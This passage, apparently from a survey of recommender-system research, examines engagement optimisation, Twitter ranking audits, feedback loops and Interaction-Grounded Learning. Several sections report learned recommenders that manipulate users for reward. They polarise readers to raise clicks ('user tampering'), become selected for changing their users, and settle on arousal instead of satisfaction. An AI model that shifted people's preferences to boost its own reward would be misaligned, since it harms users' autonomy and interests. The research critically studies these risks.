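More engagement or moreishness isn't always bad for the user in this model. Content that grabs attention is often more enjoyable too. Suppose an item's value is 1.5 + 0.4p, where p is its moreishness, and the span stays at 0.9. As p rises from 0, the user's benefit grows from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, where sessions last 11 items. Up to this point, optimising for engagement also increases her benefit. As sessions get longer still, the benefit shrinks, reaching zero at about 18.6 items per session.

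Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed with the most engagement can be worse for the user than the best available one in only two ways. It may be more moreish, meaning that it tempts her impulsive side more strongly to keep watching, or it may have a longer span but lower value. The second can happen even to a user with no impulsive side. If she wants to fix a tap, a series of five good videos worth 3 each gives her a net benefit of 10, after subtracting 1 per video for her time, while a padded series of fifteen worth 1.5 each gives her 7.5. She still chooses to watch all fifteen, so the padded series gets more engagement.

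They also work out when optimising for engagement is safe. Let α be the highest moreishness of any feed the platform could choose, and suppose the values of all of them lie within β of some number v₀. Compared with the best feed for the user, the feed with the most engagement costs her at most

2β · (session length on the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 1.5 and sessions of 10 items, this is 1.0 + 0.08, or about 1.1 out of a benefit of roughly 5. Nearly all of the 1.1 comes from the small differences in value, because the user can lose a little on every item. A platform therefore needs content of similar quality as well as content that people can stop consuming.

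A feed can drift out of this safe region without anyone making addictive posts. When a feed mixes several sources, each of its parameters is the weighted average of the sources' values. For example, if half of a feed is friends' posts with a moreishness of 0.2 and half is short clips with a moreishness of 0.8, the feed has a moreishness of 0.5. A ranking system that learns to show more clips moves the feed's moreishness towards 0.8.

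The model simplifies by treating items as independent draws from a fixed distribution and assuming that users' tastes don't change in response to what they see. It also counts the reflective part's preferences as the user's real ones, a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be inferred from behaviour. This seems reasonable for someone who wishes she had gone to bed two hours earlier, though less obviously so for someone who says he wants documentaries but is happier watching comedies.

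Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people stopped using social media as evidence that something like this happens. The participants didn't appear less happy afterwards, and some appeared happier. This is consistent with people getting little net benefit from their sessions, but impulsive scrolling isn't the only possible explanation. People might also use a service only because their friends do.

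### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

Milli and colleagues studied the gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based timeline and covered the page so the person couldn't see them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed.

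Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They rated the emotions each author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. If a tweet was political, they also identified its political leaning and said how it made them feel about their own side and the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, an angry timeline may be what she wants. Both timelines draw on her choice of accounts, so the difference between them mostly reflects the ranking. The control isn't perfect, since the ranking also influences whom people follow in the long run.

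The table shows the difference between the engagement-based timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD) of the ratings in the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expresses | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader feels | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader feels | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
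| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, participants wanted the tweets that the algorithm chose only slightly more than the newest ones. This is a weak result for a system that predicts ten kinds of reaction to every tweet, since sorting by time uses only when a tweet appeared and who wrote it. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline.

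By users' own account, the ranking showed them worse political tweets. A plausible reason is that people reply to argue with posts that annoy them, and the ranking gave replies a large weight. The audit didn't test this explanation, since it didn't vary the weights, and the weights that Twitter published date from several weeks after the audit.

In one of their preregistered hypotheses, Milli and colleagues expected the engagement-based timeline to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms also test whether users return, and that pleasant feelings should bring them back. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions.

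There is reason for caution about the results because the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey. Answering questions about some twenty tweets is also different from scrolling past them, and participants may have become tired or careless. The researchers got similar results when they checked some of the ratings by asking GPT-4 to judge the tweets' politics and emotions, but this check did not cover what users wanted to see.

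The audit measured how people felt just after reading a tweet, so it doesn't show lasting effects either. Guess and colleagues (2023) studied the Facebook and Instagram ranking algorithms for up to three months and found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other party.

### What engagement gets right

Twitter wrote on the blog of the machine-learning library TensorFlow (2019) that its metrics and user surveys both showed people were more satisfied when the best tweets came first. The company had an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with the small gain that Milli and colleagues found for tweets in general in their audit four years later. Engagement seems to carry some information about what people value, but much less when the subject is politics.

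Researchers can also easily mistake people's deliberate choices for the effects of an algorithm. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that viewers often reached extreme political videos on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other websites, although many researchers had earlier suspected that recommendations led them there step by step. Someone who subscribes to an extreme channel is probably not acting on impulse, so a system that infers interest from her viewing is probably correct.

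### Ranking by what users say they want

A platform could rank by stated preferences instead of engagement. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the answers they had collected. Each tweet got 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want to. Her new timeline was the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty she had rated, with ties broken at random.

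The new timeline had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one. But partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. In their answers, people didn't object much to hostility aimed at their opponents.

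On Facebook, by contrast, Agan and colleagues (2023) found that ranking by engagement increased the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. They attributed this to an automatic bias that people correct when they stop to think. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may work differently, because people endorse it on reflection. If so, asking users to reflect will not remove it.

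The simulation used only about twenty tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had chosen roughly half of them. Users might welcome polite posts from the other side if the sample included any. A platform could search a much larger pool, but explicit ratings are so scarce that it would rarely have the ones it needed.

Milli and colleagues also tried a variant of the rule that broke ties between tweets with the same stated-preference score in favour of those without hostility towards a political out-group. This greatly reduced hostile content compared with both the engagement-based and the chronological timelines, without showing people more tweets from their own political side. The researchers supplied the preference for less hostility, since the users had rated the tied tweets equally.

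## Systems that change the users they learn from

The Twitter audit recorded what people thought of tweets at one moment, and the theory of IGL treats users' tastes as fixed. But a recommender selects what people see, which can change what they enjoy, and their new behaviour becomes the next round of training data. The objective can therefore drift even if clicks measure satisfaction perfectly.

### A loop in seven rounds

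Suppose a service shows a user 100 posts per round, half about football and half about gardening. She enjoys half of the posts on each subject and clicks on exactly the ones she enjoys, so clicks are a perfect proxy for her enjoyment.

The service divides each new feed between football and gardening in proportion to the clicks each subject received in the previous round. The user also grows to like whichever subject she sees more. For every football post above 50 in a round, her chance of enjoying a football post rises by half a percentage point, and her chance of enjoying a gardening post falls by the same amount.

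In round 1, she clicks on 28 football posts and 22 gardening posts, an ordinary chance fluctuation. The table shows what happens on average after that.

| Round | Football posts in the feed | Football posts she enjoys | Gardening posts she enjoys | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 56 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 3 | 56 | 53% | 47% | 50 |
| 4 | 59 | 56% | 44% | 51 |
| 5 | 65 | 60% | 40% | 53 |
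| 6 | 74 | 68% | 32% | 58 |
| 7 | 85 | 80% | 20% | 71 |

If surveyed in round 7, she would say that she loves football and enjoys her feed 42% more than at the start. But she began with no preference, and the same system would have made her love gardening if chance had favoured it in round 1. With her original tastes, she would have given any feed 50 clicks, so the service has not become better at satisfying those tastes. If the feed had stayed half and half, her tastes would not have changed.

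### When interests run to extremes

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies when loops like this push interests to extremes. It represents a user's interest in an item by a number μ, positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. It also distinguishes two effects that people often confuse, the *echo chamber*, in which repeated exposure strengthens an interest or a dislike, and the *filter bubble*, in which the system narrows what it shows.

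To isolate the first effect, they consider a single item that the user sees repeatedly. Her interest is *weakly degenerate* if it eventually passes every limit, even if it keeps coming back, and *strongly degenerate* if it moves away for good. They prove that weak degeneracy needs little more than some chance of rising when interest is high and some chance of falling when it is low. Strong degeneracy follows if the steps are also bounded and interest tends to rise further when very high and fall further when very low.

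The first theorem is less alarming than it sounds because even an interest that moves up or down on a coin toss meets its conditions, since a random walk eventually passes every limit. The second theorem does describe a runaway process, but it assumes that strong interests reinforce themselves, and it doesn't apply to someone who gets bored with football after a hundred posts. Both results are proofs about assumed users, so they don't show how common such users are.

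Jiang and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 items, in which the system showed five at a time. A click changed the user's interest in an item by δ, and no click changed it by −δ. They drew each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. They write that every interest then goes to plus or minus infinity, but their second theorem supports this only when δ is positive. When δ is negative, a click lowers the interest and no click raises it, which pulls it back towards zero.

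One study compared five ways of choosing items for a user's feed. With four of them, the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. Choosing at random also made interests more extreme, though much more slowly. Better predictions usually made the problem worse, since a system that can identify which items the user likes can keep reinforcing those preferences. Adding a little random noise to a perfectly informed system made the user's interests drift faster, because it uncovered items whose appeal grew more quickly.

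The most effective remedy was a steady supply of new items combined with continued exploration. When the pool of items grew in proportion to time, random choice and two standard bandit algorithms stopped the drift. The two systems with perfect information still drove interests to extremes because they kept choosing the same kinds of item.

### Learners that gain from changing their users

The football service changes its user by accident, but a learner may also score better by changing its users, since some people are easier to predict or please. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change an algorithm causes in its own input data. A news service could change who visits by driving moderate readers away, or it could change what its existing readers click on. The shift can also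 be welcome, as when a collision warning leads to fewer collisions.

Designers often try to prevent unwanted shifts in users by making the learner *myopic*, so that it maximises only its immediate reward and has no reason to change people for the sake of later reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this safeguard in a simulated game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises its current reward by half a point but lowers the next one by a full point. A myopic learner should therefore always defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did.

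Adding *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed the result. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though none had been trained to look ahead. Learners that had cooperated in earlier rounds had higher scores at the time of selection, so the procedure copied them.

Companies that run A/B tests and keep the winner can select for systems that change their users. Even if each version of a feed is designed to maximise only the next click, a version that makes users more predictable in the first week can win a test lasting several weeks because it gets more clicks in the third week.

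Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations visited less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Because the experimenters built these shifts into the simulation, the results show only that the training method can increase them, and it did so only among learners with accuracy above 60%.

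One attempt to remove the incentive was to rotate learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from its own earlier moves. This largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

*Reinforcement learning* makes the incentive more direct because it trains a system to maximise its total reward over a sequence of actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace the incentive in a causal diagram. A recommendation can affect the user's opinions, her opinions affect her later clicks, and those clicks are the system's reward. If the system can raise its total reward this way, it can learn to do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*, and say that a system exploits it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make, with the same training, in a world where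 recommendations couldn't affect opinions.

They demonstrated the effect with simulated users who each received 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the rest. Seeing right-wing articles raised her click rate on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%, an assumption based on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

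The system learned to test a left-wing user's leanings with left-wing and centrist articles, then show her mainly right-wing articles that she rarely clicked on, and finally switch to left-wing articles for the second half of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

A rough calculation shows why this increases clicks. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate bring 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles are enough to raise her rate to 75%, the total rises to 17.3, with 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the remaining 22 left-wing articles.

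Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple policy that chose sources at random for ten articles and then used only the most successful source. It got about as many clicks as the learned strategy, and they take this as evidence that a system can do well without tampering. But about three of the ten random articles would have come from the opposing source, so the simple policy also polarised users to some extent. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a system would get without influencing opinions.

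### Predicting and penalising changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating how a new recommender would change people before anyone deploys it. They train a neural network on past logs to estimate a user's current preferences from what she has seen and chosen. They then use an assumed rule to predict her choice from these preferences, and can check the prediction against the log. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it pick the next items, simulate the user's choice, add that choice to her history and repeat.

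A recommender system that is penalised for shifting its users' preferences needs a standard for which shifts are acceptable. "Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" uses two cautious standards, the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations. The penalised system is rewarded for engagement and also for choices that the user would have valued under each standard.

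The table shows the average scores for 1,000 simulated sessions.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system gets the most engagement, but its choices would have had negative value to the users as they were at the start. The penalty reverses this but reduces engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that reduction as slight, though a company might not. The penalised system was trained on the same three measures that the table reports, so its high total is partly to be expected.

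The results were similar when the system trained on users simulated by the neural network. But the estimates were less accurate for the unpenalised long-term system, where accuracy mattered most. Its estimated total for the three measures was 8.91, when the true total was 6.33, though the estimates still ranked it below the penalised system.

All the users were simulated, and the experimenters chose a setting where manipulation would be advantageous. With real users, nobody can observe preferences directly to check the network's estimates, and a wrong assumption about how preferences lead to choices would distort them. The random feed isn't a neutral standard, since random recommendations also pushed users' interests outwards in Jiang and colleagues' simulation.

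### Which version of the user should decide

Even perfect forecasts would not settle whether a change is good for the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a separate reward function R_θ to each state of mind θ a person could be in. If no single policy is best according to all of these functions, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*.

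In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, but watching one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who loves them. The first video is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth +100. If a system adds up his reactions as they occur, the total is positive from the third video onwards, so the system converts him. Bob's current self would want the system never to show him such videos, even if he later came to like them, while his converted self would want it to always show them.

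We can't tell from the numbers which Bob is right. If we replace the videos with piano lessons that he hates at first and later loves, the same numbers would be those of a good teacher. Here we know every reward function but not which one to use, whereas in IGL the problem is that we can't see the reward in the log.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers and find a weakness in each.

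| Who judges the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | It can pay to turn Bob into someone easier to please |
| The user at the end | All earlier objections stop counting |
| The user at the start | She can never change her mind |
| The user as she would have become without the system | The system can't help her improve on that |
| The user at each moment, if the system leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
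| The user now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
| One version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Every possible version, each of which must prefer the system to inaction | Inaction may be the only option |

Judging by people's initial preferences can work against them, even though it seems to protect them from influence. Derek dreams of being a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

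Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case with two versions of the user and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that a sufficiently far-sighted system will always make the change if it can earn a higher average reward afterward than it ever could without it. A short-sighted system, by contrast, tends to favor clickbait, because clickbait gets a click now and the loss of trust comes later.

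The basic form of IGL belongs in the sixth row because it interprets the user's current reaction and optimises one step at a time. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 extension to sequences of actions optimises total reward. If users' tastes changed during a sequence and the decoder tracked those changes, the extension would belong in the first row and could increase its reward by changing users' tastes.

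Carroll and colleagues don't think the lack of a perfect answer makes the task hopeless. People often help friends whose wishes change, and they usually find an acceptable compromise without a theory of which wishes count.

### Evidence from real users

The work described so far consists of proofs and simulations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of the film site MovieLens, which found that the films people were recommended and watched became less varied over time. A feedback loop could explain this, but people's interests might also narrow without a recommender.

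Randomised experiments can separate the two explanations, though most have measured political attitudes. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) used a copy of YouTube with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next one from four recommendations. One version recommended mostly videos with the same slant as the one just watched, and the other recommended an equal mix of slants. The slanted version changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions.

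The published version, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants and reaches the same conclusion. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues noted in 2023 that their design couldn't rule out effects from long-term exposure or on especially susceptible people.

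Other research suggests that users' own choices matter more than YouTube's recommendations. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes the researcher Manoel Ribeiro as saying that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they normally do. This fits the studies of extreme videos mentioned earlier, though it doesn't explain how viewers came to make their usual choices.

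The Facebook and Instagram experiments in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) lasted much longer. During the 2020 US election campaign, the researchers replaced some users' normal feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly in up to three months.

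Two experiments on X did find that feed ranking can change attitudes within days. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. When participants saw fewer of these posts, their feelings towards the other party became less negative, as The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports. The researchers decided which posts to move, so the result doesn't show that a system learns to change attitudes this way.

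Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues studied 4,965 active X users in the United States in 2023. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the algorithmic feed moved users towards conservative views, and the effect persisted after they returned to a chronological feed.

### What a short trial can miss

Switching off a feed can't reveal effects that persist without it. Suppose that in round 7 researchers switch our football fan to a feed that is half football and half gardening. Her clicks drop immediately from 71 to 50, but her tastes stay the same, because an even feed doesn't change them in this example. The researchers would conclude that the algorithm affects how much she uses the service but not what she likes, even though it created her taste for football. The Facebook and Instagram experiments found the same combination,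 a large drop in use and no significant change in attitudes. The experiments don't show that the algorithms had changed people earlier, but they can't rule it out.

Slow changes are also hard to detect. A trial that compares two groups of 1,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.125 standard deviations. If a feed moved its users by 0.005 standard deviations a week, the difference after ten weeks would be 0.05, and the trial would miss it about four times in five. After a year, the difference would be about 0.26, which the same trial would almost certainly detect. Extrapolating from a short trial can also overstate the change over a year, because an effect measured after ten days may later fade.

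Trials that assign individuals to different feeds leave most of the feedback loop between users and the ranking algorithm unchanged. Both groups still see posts by people who write for the existing algorithm, and their friends still use the normal feed. If ranking changes what a whole community writes, the change reaches both groups, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

The theory predicts changes in which content people enjoy, but these experiments mostly asked about parties and policies. A feed could shift a user's interest from gardening to football without changing her opinion of either party. A better test would randomly assign new users to different feeds before they had seen any recommendations, ask them regularly what they enjoy and want to see, and later give everyone the same feed to see which differences remain.

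## What the decoded reward tracks on recommendation data

Facebook and X decided by hand how many points each reaction was worth. IGL is meant to learn these values from the data, and Maghakian and colleagues tested whether it could replace hand-made rewards on Facebook news posts and on Microsoft's image service. Neither test included users' own reports of satisfaction, so a policy could do well in both while its decoder tracked something other than satisfaction.

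### Simulated readers of five news outlets

The news test uses posts that ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and *The New York Times* published on their official Facebook pages between May and November 2016. The dataset contains each post's text and its total numbers of comments, shares and emoji reactions. It doesn't record how individual readers reacted, so Maghakian and colleagues simulated readers, treating each outlet's audience as one type of user with its own way of reacting.

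In each round, the learner is given the outlet the reader follows and picks one post from a selection. The simulator has a label for whether that post leaves this type of reader satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied. It draws a reaction from a fixed distribution that depends only on the outlet and the label, then shows the learner the reaction but not the label. The learner is the three-state version of IGL-P, and the only meaning it is given in advance is that an angry reaction is negative.

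Maghakian and colleagues compared it with two contextual bandits whose rewards resembled ones that Facebook had used.

| Policy | What it maximises | Audiences for which it ended up pursuing dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji policy | Emoji reactions other than likes | CBS News, CNN |
| Comment policy | Comments | ABC News, Fox News, *The New York Times* |
| IGL-P, three states | Decoded reward | None |

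Each audience fared badly under one of the two fixed rewards. In the simulation, CBS News and CNN readers use many of the emoji to express dissatisfaction, so a policy rewarded for emoji reactions shows them more of what they dislike. The policy rewarded for comments worked well for CBS News readers but raised dissatisfaction in three of the five audiences.

These results depend on labels that Maghakian and colleagues derived from the posts' reaction totals and a numerical representation of each outlet. Readers did not supply the labels. If readers often press "love" on posts they later regret reading, the labels could count those posts as satisfying, and a decoder that made the same mistake would score well.

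The simulator also guarantees that IGL-P's assumption holds, because the reaction depends on the post only through the label. The assumption might fail for real readers, who could press "sad" for an obituary and "haha" for a cartoon and be equally glad to have seen both.

IGL-P also had information about what an angry reaction means, which the policies it was compared with lacked. The emoji policy counted anger as a success, and the comment policy ignored it. A hand-made reward that subtracted points for anger would have been a fairer baseline. Without one, we can't tell how much of IGL-P's advantage comes from learning a separate decoder for each audience.

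Anger is a questionable negative signal for news, because IGL-P requires that satisfied users never send that signal. Someone who reads about a corrupt official may be angry at the official but glad to have read the article.

Maghakian and colleagues present the experiment as a test of a suggestion by Neophytou and colleagues (2022) that recommenders might serve some groups worse because those groups use them differently. The simulator assumes that the audiences react differently, so its results show that such differences can lead to unequal service, but not that they explain the inequalities on real platforms.

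### Reactions from Windows users

The image test uses reactions from real people on a service that Microsoft Research identifies as Windows Spotlight. It has a strong baseline, the policy Microsoft was already running, which was a contextual bandit with a reward that engineers had built by hand from several kinds of feedback. According to *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, a 2022 workshop paper by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, this policy got more clicks than one that maximised clicks and more likes than one that maximised likes. Its engineers had also used about ten times as much historical data.

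The researchers couldn't observe satisfaction, so they counted clicks, likes and dislikes. In the table, a value of 1 means the same count as under the production policy, and the brackets contain 95% intervals. The two periods cover different dates.

| Period and policy | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: IGL-P, two states | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |
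| First: IGL-P, three states | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |
| Second: IGL-P, three states | 1.010 (1.000–1.020) | 1.026 (1.006–1.049) | 0.918 (0.890–0.955) |
| Second: click maximisation | 0.979 (0.968–0.990) | 0.959 (0.935–0.977) | 1.311 (1.234–1.348) |

The two-state version got 34% more dislikes and 5% fewer likes than the production policy, with no clear change in clicks. AIhub compares the mistake to seeing a dog shake with fear at a lawn mower and interpreting this rare reaction as pleasure.

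This result is the best evidence that a decoder can track the wrong variable outside a simulation. The reactions were real and contained a lot of information about which image a user had seen, but some of them expressed dislike. We don't know how many people the error would have affected, because Maghakian and colleagues published only ratios. A 34% increase in dislikes could mean four per 10,000 views instead of three.

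Maghakian and colleagues describe the three-state version's first-period results inconsistently. In 2022 they wrote that it "directionally improves" on the hand-made reward. Beside the table in the 2023 paper, they call it "equivalent" to the baseline, but in the discussion they write that it outperforms the baseline. The first-period figures don't establish equivalence or improvement. All three intervals include 1, and the one for dislikes extends from 25% fewer to 27% more, so the policy could be noticeably better or worse.

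The benefit of the third state is also clearer for likes than for dislikes. If we treat the estimates for the two versions as independent, they differ by about three standard errors for likes but only about 1.4 for dislikes. Both versions used data from the same period, so a direct comparison might be more precise, but Maghakian and colleagues don't report one.

### The baseline for the click comparison

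The 2023 paper captions its second-period results as relative to a policy that maximises clicks. This can't be right, because that policy has its own row, whose values would all be 1 if it were the baseline. On their conference poster, Maghakian and colleagues give the same IGL-P figures as changes relative to the production policy, so that is almost certainly the baseline for both rows.

On this reading, dividing one row by the other shows that IGL-P got about 3% more clicks than click maximisation, 7% more likes and 30% fewer dislikes. It also did slightly better than the production policy on likes and dislikes. This gives some support to the claim in the discussion, although the poster sums up the result as "matches production policy".

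The policy designed to get clicks received fewer of them than the other policies, including one that used a hand-made reward and didn't infer a hidden one. Maghakian and colleagues take the click result as evidence for three reward states, but using several kinds of feedback may be enough to produce this advantage, because a policy that learns only from clicks has less information about each image.

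### Logs or live users

It is also unclear whether anyone used the new policy. In their discussion, Maghakian and colleagues call the test an experiment "deployed" in the product, and Microsoft Research uses the same word. But when describing their method, they say the contexts come from "logged production data", which suggests they evaluated the policy on past interactions.

Researchers can use the weighting described earlier to estimate people's immediate reactions to a new policy from such a log, but not their reactions after months with it, because nobody in the log had that experience.

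The test also provides little evidence about individual habits. Each user reacted only once, and the researchers state that the production data included no user information. The decoder could have learned how reactions varied with the recorded context, but not how one person's reactions changed over time.

Maghakian and colleagues report no survey and no long-term outcome for either test. In 2022 they acknowledged that evaluating IGL is an open problem when there is no true reward to compare against, and they suggested checking whether the decoded reward predicts later events with an obvious meaning, such as subscription renewals. Without such a check, the production test shows how the policy changed three kinds of reaction, and the claim that it increased satisfaction is an inference from those changes.

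### How a decoder can settle on arousal

The proofs behind IGL would also hold if satisfaction were replaced by any other hidden variable that met the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues, for example, state their assumptions for any hidden reward of 0 or 1, so outrage could meet them just as pleasure could.

A constructed example with ten items and one type of user illustrates this. An item *arouses* the user if it holds her attention through curiosity or outrage, and it *satisfies* her if she is glad to have seen it.

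| Item | Chance of arousing her | Chance of satisfying her |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 80% |
| Each of the other eight | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice | 12% | 10% |

Suppose her reaction reveals only whether she is aroused. In the 2021 objective, L = (V(π) − V(π_bad))·Δψ, V(π) is then the share of rounds in which the policy arouses her, and Δψ is the decoder's separation between aroused and unaroused reactions. For the two best items, this gives:

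Always A: L = (0.9 − 0.12)·Δψ = 0.78Δψ

Always B: L = (0.3 − 0.12)·Δψ = 0.18Δψ

The decoder's separation is the same in both lines, so the learner picks A, which satisfies the user 20% of the time, whereas B would have satisfied her 80%.

Regret measured in arousal is still guaranteed to grow no faster than T^(2/3). Measured in satisfaction, the learner loses 0.6 per round, so its regret grows linearly with T.

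IGL-P makes the same choice. After an aroused reaction, the posterior probability is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 for A and 0.3/1.2 = 0.25 for B. Both exceed 0.2, twice the prior, so the decoder returns 1 for every aroused reaction to either item. The decoded reward averages 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B.

We can also check Zhang and colleagues' two conditions on expected rewards. With ten items, the expected rewards must sum to less than 5, and the best item's expected reward must exceed α/(K − α). The last column gives this threshold with α set to the sum.

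| Hidden variable | Sum over the ten items | Best item | Value the best item must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Satisfaction | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.11 |

Arousal and satisfaction both easily meet these conditions, which prevent the learner from confusing a variable with its opposite but don't help it choose between two rare variables. Here the choice depends on the feedback. The reaction reveals only arousal, so a decoder can recover arousal perfectly but can't recover satisfaction.

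Conditional independence also fails for satisfaction, however closely satisfaction and arousal are related within each item. Item A satisfies the user 20% of the time and fails to arouse her only 10% of the time, so it must arouse her at least half of the times it satisfies her. Item B satisfies her 80% of the time but arouses her only 30% of the time, so it can arouse her at most 37.5% of the times it satisfies her. Her reactions when satisfied therefore differ between A and B, which the assumption rules out.

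An operator who could observe satisfaction would notice this, but the logged reactions fit the assumption perfectly with arousal as the hidden variable. As with the mountain and car photos, a larger log wouldn't help, because the model makes the same predictions whether the hidden variable is labeled "satisfaction" or "arousal". *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) makes the same point about recommender models in general.

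The numbers are invented, but the problem extends beyond the disliked news articles mentioned earlier. The 2022 workshop paper also cites a study of Spotify listening in which users disliked half of the content they clicked on.

### When reactions reveal both

Most real feedback carries some information about both variables. Suppose the user clicks whenever she is aroused and presses "like" 5% of the times she is satisfied. Her feedback then breaks conditional independence whichever variable we choose as the reward. If we choose satisfaction, her clicks still depend on the item, because A arouses her more often than B when she is satisfied. If we choose arousal, her likes still depend on the item, because B satisfies her more often than A when she is aroused.

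The assumption holds again if the hidden variable has four values, one for each combination of aroused or not and satisfied or not. But the guarantee by Zhang and colleagues covers only two reward states, and a learner with four would need to know which ones to pursue. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) uses a similar model, in which each item has unobserved enrichment and temptation values. It estimates them from behaviour together with explicit feedback about the items and about what users could be doing elsewhere.

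The 2021 IGL objective favours whichever signal changes most between the learned policy and random play. Here that signal is clicks, so IGL does not find satisfaction on its own by using the likes. A decoder that counts clicks scores 0.78 with a policy that always shows A. A decoder that counts only likes does best with B, but it scores only 0.035, because 4% of views bring a like, compared with 0.5% under random play.

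Making likes more common doesn't solve the problem. If the user pressed "like" every time she was satisfied, the decoder that counts likes would score 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70, still below the 0.78 for arousal. The learner would choose arousal despite having a perfect signal of satisfaction, because the gap between the best item and random play is larger for arousal than for satisfaction.

IGL-P decodes each reaction separately, so it counts both a like on B and a click on A as successes and gives each a reward of 1. With likes at 5%, the average decoded reward is about 0.9 for A and at most 0.34 for B, since most views of B bring no reaction. An engineer who knew that likes were a better sign of satisfaction could give them more points, as X does with some rare actions, but IGL-P has no such setting for positive reactions.

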